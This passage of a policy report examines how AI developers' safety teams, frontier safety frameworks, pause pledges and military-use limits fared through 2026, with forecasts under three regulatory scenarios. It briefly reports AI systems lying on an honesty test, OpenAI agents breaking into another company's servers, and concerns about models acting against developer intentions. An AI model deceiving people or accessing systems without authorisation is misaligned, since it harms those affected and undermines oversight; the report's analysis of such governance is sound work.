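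Seven events are too few for a firm conclusion. The window covers about a quarter of the 45 months from March 2023 to November 2026, so if the events were randomly timed, there would be a roughly 13 percent chance that none fell within it. The two events of July 2026 may be parts of one decision, which would reduce the count to six.

The result also depends on what counts as a safety team. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs among the staff who reviewed its products for privacy and legal risks, saying it was automating routine decisions. Counting these cuts would put one event inside the window, although the staff worked more on Meta's products in general than on the dangers of its AI models.

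Developers could also have cut safety work in 2025 without closing a team. In April of that year, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, when some testers had previously had months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The report is the best evidence of a cut during the period of low federal pressure, but its sources attributed the shorter testing time to competition.

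Rising regulatory pressure might not have protected safety teams anyway. SB 53 does not specify who must do the work it requires or whom they must report to. A stronger law of this kind would raise the penalty for lacking a document but barely change the penalty for lacking a team. A developer could legally disband a research group while adding staff to write reports. The timing of the cuts is therefore better evidence about laws that leave staffing to the developer than about regulation in general.

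### Competition, strategy and share sales

Competition gives developers a lasting reason to move staff and computing power from safety to products. This explanation fits Leike's complaint and the shorter testing times. But all the leading developers faced competition throughout these years, and Google DeepMind's safety team grew while OpenAI's Superalignment team collapsed. Competition may explain the general shift away from safety, but not why particular teams closed when they did.

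Disputes over strategy explain OpenAI's 2024 losses better. Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and Leike had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. When both left, the Superalignment team lost its most senior defenders. This fits Kelly and Dobbin's account of programs that last because specialists defend them. OpenAI's later closures are also consistent with that account, but they could also reflect the company's frequent reorganisations.

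OpenAI's preparation for a share sale could explain only the changes of 2026. The Financial Times linked the preparedness changes to the sale, and a company may want a simpler structure before it faces investors. But NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported on September 12 that OpenAI would delay the sale, and OpenAI confirmed the three dismissals a month later. Selling shares also gives a company reasons to keep safety staff, because shareholders can sue if it misleads them about its risks. Anthropic filed to sell shares in the same year without any reported closure of a safety team.

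Researchers inside the companies also exert pressure. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers organising at OpenAI and Anthropic to change how their employers behave. A company that loses such people may struggle to replace them, which gives them leverage that doesn't depend on regulation. But they can lose that leverage by leaving. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in early October and argued publicly that AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants. He can now criticise the company more freely but no longer has a say in what it discloses.

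## Which AI safety commitments lasted and which were weakened

Outsiders can rarely count a developer's safety staff, but they can compare successive versions of its published commitments. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires some of what developers used to do voluntarily, so a developer that still publishes a frontier safety framework may be doing so because it promised to or only because the law requires it.

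### How many White House and Seoul promises companies met

When President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House stayed in place. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks how well 16 companies met them. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. A company scored a point only if it had published evidence of meeting the indicator by December 31, 2024, and news reports and leaks did not count as evidence.

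The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17 percent on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Together, the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) met about eight of their 15 indicators.

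A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own. The scores also don't measure whether companies kept up their practices after Trump revoked the order, because the audit ended three weeks earlier. Someone could repeat the audit with evidence from 2026 to see which practices had disappeared.

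At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025. Eight of those frameworks included conditions for halting development, so only 40 percent of the signatories had put that part of the promise into their policies. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023 and has an interest in their success, but anyone can check its count.

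That left eight companies without a framework. Two of them, Z.ai and Mistral, still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's July index, which did not assess the other six. The institute lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress two years after Seoul.

DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a domestic set of commitments in December 2024. Neither had published a framework by June 2026.

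### Changes to the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In October 2024 the company revised the policy but kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

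Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, omits that commitment (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic can also justify going ahead partly by comparing the risks of its models with those of competitors' models. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect directors, must approve.

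In the new policy, Anthropic also added commitments to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to have a third party review about once a year whether it had followed its own procedures. These checks make its decisions easier to examine but do not require it to stop.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, let the company deploy a model only if it rated the remaining risk "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if it rated that risk "high" or lower. The second version, from April 2025, still restricts both deployment and development. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy models with "High" capabilities "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized", and models with "Critical" capabilities need safeguards even during development.

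But the second version also added a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other developers' models. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, OpenAI can do this only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. These conditions make the clause fairly narrow, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

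Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google would "put on hold further deployment or development", or take other steps to keep the model below the dangerous level. In February 2025, Google added that its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules. Under the April 2026 version, Google releases a model "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable", but the framework does not specify who that is.

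The Future of Life Institute concludes that Google has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. METR still counted the September 2025 version of Google's policy among those with conditions for halting both development and deployment. Both can be right if Google can still stop a model but no longer commits to doing so in a defined situation.

Meta made the bluntest commitment in its earlier framework, writing "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta replaced this framework in April 2026. According to the institute's summary of the new process, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The summary does not list stopping development as an option, although requiring more safeguards could delay a model for a long time. The new framework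 is broader in other ways, and covers the risk that people lose control of an AI system, which the old one did not.

The Google and OpenAI clauses date from the months after Trump revoked the executive order, when federal pressure was low. Anthropic and Meta changed their policies in 2026, after SB 53 took effect. So two of the four changes came when regulation was lightest, but none of the main safety team closures did. Four events are too few to show a pattern, though, and neither the order nor SB 53 required anyone to promise a pause.

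### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic attributed its decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the policy, Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the worry is about less responsible developers taking the lead.

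Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the policy had put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous abilities it was testing for. If a test result could stop the company's main business, the staff who interpret the test have a strong reason to find the model harmless. Silicon Valley Bank did something similar after breaching a limit, when it changed the assumptions in its interest-rate model instead of changing its bond holdings. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

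In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some now think no developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

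Anthropic's argument is plausible when its rivals are close behind, because they would soon build what it had declined to. It is weaker when Anthropic is well ahead, since a pause would delay a dangerous capability for everyone. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most developers probably do, but if they all act on it, nobody pauses. One of the institute's reviewers made this objection to the competitor clauses in general.

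Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026 a pause would have cost it far more revenue, and a federal law binding its rivals looked less likely. In the keep-or-cut inequality, C had risen and q, the chance of a rule, had fallen. This is the clearest case of an AI developer citing weak regulation as a reason for dropping a safety commitment, an outcome critics had predicted in 2024. But Anthropic also cited competition, and it did not say how much each reason mattered.

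Anthropic still showed some restraint after dropping the promise. In spring 2026, it restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and waited until June to publicly release a successor with more safeguards. Limiting a release costs a company less than halting training, so these decisions don't show whether Anthropic would still halt training.

SB 53 would not have preserved Anthropic's pause commitment. It requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The pause commitment was then still in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. Gallagher, writing about the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, calls the compliance framework significantly thinner and says it attaches no binding safeguards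 to its risk levels. The framework does cover cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy leaves out. But because SB 53 enforces whatever a company writes in its framework, it gives companies a reason to promise less there.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. The finding comes from its AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas. The institute gave the reviewers evidence on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, with a cutoff of June 3, 2026. Each reviewer graded only some of the areas and decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

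| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Anthropic received the best grade for its framework five months after removing the commitment that had made the framework unusual. The grades compare each company with a fixed standard, so they do not measure how much it has changed. Small differences in grades mean little, because the index lists OpenAI's average of 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

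Axios notes that several reviewers, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers like itself, whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls.

These leanings matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, because anyone can check that finding against the companies' documents. The documents support it, though less clearly for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI kept a rule for stopping. Russell went further than the documents justify when he said companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's clause, for example, does not allow a change that raises the overall risk of severe harm.

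### Rules left in place but disputed in practice

A company can also keep a commitment in its policy and interpret it narrowly. Gallagher describes three examples that the Midas Project found.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics said the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

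The same month, Google released an update to a reasoning mode called Deep Think that scored 84.6 percent on a difficult test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 percent for the model it was supposedly based on. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". The company at first relied on its evaluations of the older model, then said it had done more. It published a report on a newer model a week later.

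xAI set the clearest threshold and appears to have broken it soonest. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

At least one framework may have worked as intended. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that OpenAI paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, in August 2026 after rating GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. If this account from a small news site is right, a framework with a competitor clause stopped expensive work at least once, so a weakened commitment can still have some effect.

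### Limits on military use

Developers also loosened their limits on military work. No law had required these limits, so they are a good test of what companies do voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute traces the changes company by company.

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025, citing a "complex geopolitical landscape". OpenAI had deleted "military and warfare" from its prohibited uses in January 2024. In November 2024, Meta exempted US agencies and their contractors from its general ban on military uses. Anthropic began supplying its models to US defence and intelligence agencies the same month, through a partnership with the software company Palantir.

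Three of these four changes came before federal pressure on AI developers fell in January 2025, so deregulation cannot explain those three. Government contracts are a more likely reason. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies also argued that democracies need advanced AI to defend themselves, and people who agree would not see the earlier bans as safety measures worth keeping.

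In February 2026, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow "any lawful use" of its models, keeping its bans on using them for mass domestic surveillance or to control fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign firms, and ordered commanders to remove its products. Voss reports that a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful in August.

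The climate alliance collapsed after politicians threatened its members, but Anthropic kept these limits even after the government punished it. Anthropic also had a lot to lose by giving way, because its reputation with employees and customers depends partly on such limits. OpenAI's experience suggests that reputation matters, since it added a clause against the intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans after a public backlash against its own Pentagon agreement.

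### New collective promises

As companies withdrew their promises to pause alone, they became more willing to discuss slowing down together. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind all expressed support for an option to pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that each would act only if developers in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. On September 12, within nine hours of one another, the leaders of the four biggest developers endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

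Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that these talks began before the September announcements. At the end of September, the three companies joined Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

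These promises are too recent to count as kept or broken. Researchers will be able to do an audit like Wang and colleagues' only if the companies publish evidence of what they did. The team identified the lack of any means of monitoring as the main design flaw in the 2023 commitments.

### Practices that continued, and whether the law required them

Published safety frameworks have lasted. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had one in June 2026, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had updated theirs that year. SB 53 now requires large developers to have one, and New York's RAISE Act soon will. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act, also calls for one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed only its safety chapter, and Meta has declined to sign.

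These five companies published their first frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not prompt them to start. But it now requires them to have frameworks, so their recent behaviour no longer shows whether they would keep them voluntarily. Smaller Seoul signatories such as Magic, a coding start-up, probably fall outside SB 53's rules for large developers. Their record of updating their frameworks would be better evidence of whether voluntary commitments last.

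Reports on individual models have a similar history. They were among the 2023 White House commitments, and the leading developers published them for major releases. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Meta promised in April 2026, three months after the law took effect, to publish a "preparedness report" with each frontier release, so the law may well have prompted the promise.

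Outside testing is partly voluntary. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how it uses outside evaluators but does not require it to hire any. The EU code calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because of the range of its outside testing. But OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished their tests only after employees had used the model widely for some time. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also pay some of their outside evaluators, which makes those evaluators less independent.

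AI companies may have cut back on human uplift trials, a costly kind of test in which researchers give some volunteers access to a model and measure how much it helps them with a dangerous task, such as planning the production of a pathogen. METR cites such trials in Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In 2026 the institute found none for the leading models it examined at the nine companies. Developers may have decided that trials were unnecessary because their models were obviously capable enough to need safeguards. But the trials are also slow, and few outsiders would notice if they stopped, so the model would also predict their decline.

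Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, have continued even though neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them. Meta's bounties now cover catastrophic risks. Bounties are cheap and help companies fix problems that could embarrass them, so the inequality predicts their survival.

Developers have also continued to share information about threats, and the practice grew while federal pressure was low. In 2025, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to tell one another about vulnerabilities, attacks and dangerous capabilities. The forum said in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which ones or what they had shared.

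The table sorts the main commitments by outcome. "Kept because required" means a company still follows the practice but a law now requires it to, whatever its original reasons. The EU code also requires signatories to base decisions about developing and releasing a model on whether the risks are acceptable. This is weaker than the old pause commitments because the company defines what is acceptable.

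| Commitment | Outcome by late 2026 | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Kept because required | SB 53 since January 2026; RAISE Act from January 2027; EU rules |
| Publish a safety framework: Z.ai, Mistral | Never met, as of June 2026 | None in US state law unless they qualify as large developers; Mistral has signed the EU code |
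| Report on major new models | Kept because required | SB 53; RAISE Act from January 2027; EU rules require reports to regulators |
| Outside testing | Kept, with gaps | Disclosure only under SB 53; EU code generally expects it |
| Bug bounties | Kept | None under SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
| Share threat information with other developers | Kept, though details are secret | None for sharing with rivals |
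| Pause if safeguards are inadequate: Anthropic | Dropped as a firm commitment | No state duty to pause; EU code requires an acceptable-risk decision |
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate: OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Weakened | Same as for Anthropic |
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate: Meta | Weakened | No state duty to pause; Meta has not signed the EU code |
| General bans on military use: OpenAI, Google | Dropped | None |
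| General ban on military use: Meta | Weakened by exceptions | None |
| No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons: Anthropic | Kept, despite government pressure | None specific to AI developers |

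## Forecasts for AI developers under lighter, unchanged and heavier regulation

Most of the measured retention rates come from banks, so a forecast for AI developers has to start with banks and adjust for the differences. AI developers have no examiners in their offices, no deposit insurance and little history of binding rules. They also face faster-moving competition, and some of their founders say they entered the field to make AI safer.

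### Where the comparison with banks fails

The largest US banks have government examiners working in their offices all year. AI developers have none, so deregulation cannot suddenly remove their supervisors, as the move to Dallas did for the thrifts. This makes a sharp change in behaviour after deregulation a little less likely. But it also makes developers more likely to retain safety investments in form only, because no official would notice if a testing team kept its name but lost its computing power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. No law requires the company to let them in.

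Deposit insurance encourages banks to take risks, because depositors who will be repaid even if a bank fails have little reason to avoid a reckless one. Supervision partly makes up for this. Investors in an AI developer have no such guarantee, so they should care about risks that would mainly hurt the company, such as the theft of a model. This raises the forecast for security measures. The forecast should be lower for safeguards that mainly protect outsiders. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, even if a catastrophe costs far more than the company is worth, and no public insurer has a financial reason to demand precautions, because none would have to pay for the damage.

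The short history of binding rules also lowers the forecast. Federal contractors kept their hiring gains after their duties ended, perhaps because they had spent years building better methods, but California's SB 53 will be only three years old at the end of 2028. Its penalties are also small. Gallagher points out that the maximum is $1 million per violation, while investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. On the other hand, repealing such a light law would remove little pressure, and the leading developers published their frameworks before any law required them, just as many large banks had risk committees before Dodd-Frank. For frameworks, these considerations roughly cancel out.

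Competition lowers the forecast most, but mainly for practices that delay a release. A bank can keep lending while it runs a stress test, but a developer that holds back a model for a month may lose customers to a rival. Developers have resisted even voluntary delays. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary federal review of the most advanced models. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days and the signed version 30, after industry pushback. Trump said of the earlier version that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead (Fortune, 2026).

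The founders' commitment, by contrast, helps sustain safety practices. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because they attract staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He is describing his own strategy, so this is weak evidence of how often rivals change. Anthropic also dropped its pause commitment under the same founders who made it. Their influence probably helps preserve practices with moderate costs, especially at Anthropic, but does much less to preserve a promise to stop the company's main business.

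### From retention rates to probabilities

The table pairs each AI practice with the closest practice that has an available retention rate. The bank figures come from the 2019 survey and are based on an assumed 15 respondents from large banks, a number that fits both percentages.

| Type of practice | Observed retention | Estimate from Laplace's rule | Closest practice at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
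| Cheap governance structure, such as a risk committee | about 93%, or 14 of 15 | 88% | Publishing a safety framework |
| Recurring analysis, such as a stress test | about 60%, or 9 of 15, who planned to continue unchanged | 59% | Outside testing before release |
| Unqualified pause commitment | 0 of 4 | 17% | A new pause commitment |

Laplace's rule estimates the chance that something will happen next time if it has happened in s of n earlier cases:

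(s + 1) / (n + 2)

All four developers with a pause commitment weakened it. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next such pledge weakens is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 83 percent. The simple proportion, 4 out of 4, would imply certainty, which four cases are too few to justify.

The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of seeing four weakened pledges in a row is p⁴, so higher rates get more weight. The average of p with those weights is the area under p⁵ divided by the area under p⁴, or 1/6 divided by 1/5, which is 5/6. Jeffreys' version instead starts with more weight on rates near 0 and 1, uses (s + ½) / (n + 1), and yields 90 percent.

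Both versions treat the four companies as independent, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all referred to their competitors when they weakened their promises. If one company's retreat gives the next a reason to follow, the four retreats provide less evidence about how long such promises last than four independent decisions would.

A standard correction divides the number of cases, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess, the four companies count as 1.6 independent cases, and Laplace's rule gives 72 percent. If three of the companies had copied the first, there would be one independent case and the estimate would be 67 percent.

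However, a fifth developer in the same race would have the same reasons to follow the others, so copying does not make its pledge safer, and 83 percent may even be too low. The correction matters more for a pledge made under different conditions, such as after a law imposes the same limits on every rival, because the existing cases provide little evidence about that situation.

Laplace's rule also does not account for how long pledges last. The original commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic lasted about 9, 16 and 29 months. A pledge made in mid-2027 would have to last only 18 months to survive until the end of 2028, so its chance is somewhat better than the 17 percent in the table.

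### How earlier forecasts turned out

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that responsible scaling policies on their own "will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher reports. They reasoned that a developer depends on investors and suppliers of computing power who will not accept commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company founded for safety has to behave like one that maximises profit.

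The prediction was right about the pause commitments but not about the policies as a whole, since all four developers that weakened those commitments still publish a framework. It had no deadline or probability, so nobody can score it exactly. Anthropic cited competition and weak regulation as its reasons, which is close to the predicted mechanism, though nothing published shows that investors demanded the change.

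An earlier essay, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, was more hopeful. The essay, whose author helped refine the idea of such policies, argued that they would make a pause more likely if a developer could not put protective measures in place quickly enough. It also warned that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. OpenAI reportedly paused a large training run in August 2026 after applying its own framework, which gives the hopeful view some support.

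Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, expected few pauses. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), 85 forecasters gave a 2.5 percent chance that one of the three companies would announce a halt to all training runs above a certain size before 2026. None is known to have done so. A narrower question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), was whether the same companies would pause a model before 2025 because they had found dangerous capabilities, and the answer was no for all three. These results support low estimates for the years up to 2025, but both model capabilities and developers' behaviour changed in 2026.

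### Live forecasts on testing and regulation

The most relevant open question is *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, which the Metaculus user sandman posted in 2025. In October 2025, 49 forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that a developer would release at least one frontier model in 2029 without an outside evaluation of its dangerous capabilities.

Metaculus forecasters gave about a 35 percent chance that the United States would require safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029 (*Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). That was more than a year before Democrats won both houses of Congress, so the figure is probably too low now.

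Manifold users, who bet with play money, put the chance of a new federal AI safety requirement in 2026 at 26 percent that May, in the market *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Mandatory risk assessments, safety tests and incident reports count, so the voluntary reviews in Trump's June order would not seem to qualify. In March 2026, the market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* put the chance of a federal law overriding state AI laws at 24 percent. Even partial preemption would count, but no such law has passed and less than a month remains, so the chance is now much lower.

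A single trader set the 50 percent price in Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?*, so it is very weak evidence of whether Congress will pre-empt the law. The market's rules are still useful because they require a federal statute that overrides major provisions of SB 53 and exclude executive orders.

On Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?*, 96 forecasters gave a 10 percent chance in July 2026 that one of the three chief executives would commit to specific limits on how independently the company's AI systems can act. Two months later, the leaders of the largest developers endorsed slower development, but such a general call would not count under the question's wording, which requires specific limits.

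None of these questions asks about safety staff or whom a head of safety reports to.

### Three scenarios to the end of 2028

The scenarios depend on the rules in force on June 30, 2028, which leaves developers six months to respond. The scenario probabilities and those in the forecast table below are this report's own estimates.

**Lighter regulation** has an estimated 5 percent chance. In this scenario, a federal law would override the main duties in California's SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, without creating a federal duty to publish a framework or test models.

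In March 2026, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without adding federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks, according to Gallagher. The president cannot easily do this alone, because only Congress can clearly override state laws, as the State of AI Report explains.

Congress has shown more interest in overriding state AI laws in exchange for federal audits. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected even this draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*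 (2026). They are unlikely to pass a weaker bill after taking control of Congress in January 2027.

In the **unchanged regulation** scenario, which has an estimated probability of 55 percent, current U.S. state and European rules continue, perhaps with small amendments. The scenario also includes a federal law that overrides state rules but imposes duties about as strict, since such a law would change little for the largest developers.

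**Heavier regulation** has an estimated 40 percent chance. In this scenario, a federal law or binding order requires outside testing of the most capable models before release, or lets officials block a release.

Heavier regulation could follow a serious incident or a deal in Congress. In November 2026, Amodei proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. Anthropic (2026) had published a less ambitious framework in June. According to The Decoder, it would require a risk report at least every six months and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and would let the government block risky models. Anthropic also wanted Congress to override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

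Democrats are planning many AI bills for 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a strong bill within months, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He wrote the morning after the election, when it looked as if Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and up to 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to end debate on a bill.

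They would also need the president's support or enough votes to override his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the administration prefers light regulation and might veto a bill. On Hashim's figures, an override would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill after such a heavy defeat, but Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

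An incident might not be enough either. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the White House responded only with the voluntary accord of September 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, though the one-page accord mentions possible future laws. The 40 percent estimate is therefore only slightly above the 35 percent that Metaculus forecasters gave in 2025. Their question had a later deadline and would also count weaker requirements.

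### The forecast table

"The five developers" are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The first three columns each give the probabilities if one scenario happens. The last column gives the average of those three, using the 5, 55 and 40 percent weights.

| Outcome by December 31, 2028 (this report's own estimates) | Lighter | Unchanged | Heavier | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
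| At least four of the five developers have a current published safety framework | 85% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Outsiders test every frontier model from the five before its release in the second half of 2028 | 15% | 30% | 65% | 43% |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together have more than 373 full-time safety staff | 80% | 85% | 95% | 89% |
| Safety staff are less than 3.4% of all employees at those four companies | 75% | 70% | 55% | 64% |
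| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta has an unqualified pause commitment | 4% | 8% | 25% | 15% |
| At least one of the five has stopped a training run or delayed a release by 30 days or more for safety reasons since January 2027 | 70% | 75% | 85% | 79% |
| Anthropic still applies a wait of at least 14 days before a new model helps build its successor | 35% | 40% | 75% | 54% |
| At least two of the five have an independent head of safety | 15% | 20% | 45% | 30% |

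Most estimates differ little between lighter and unchanged regulation, because current state laws require little beyond documents and reports, and European rules would remain even if Congress overrode the state laws. Only heavier regulation would significantly change the incentives for testing and pausing.

For frameworks, the bank evidence suggests that a company has about an 88 percent chance of keeping a cheap governance practice. The chance that at least four of the five developers would keep their frameworks is about 89 percent if they decide independently and 88 percent if they all copy one another. The estimate under lighter regulation is slightly lower because developers have had less practice than banks. The forecast covers only whether developers keep the documents, and a developer could keep its framework while removing most of the promises in it.

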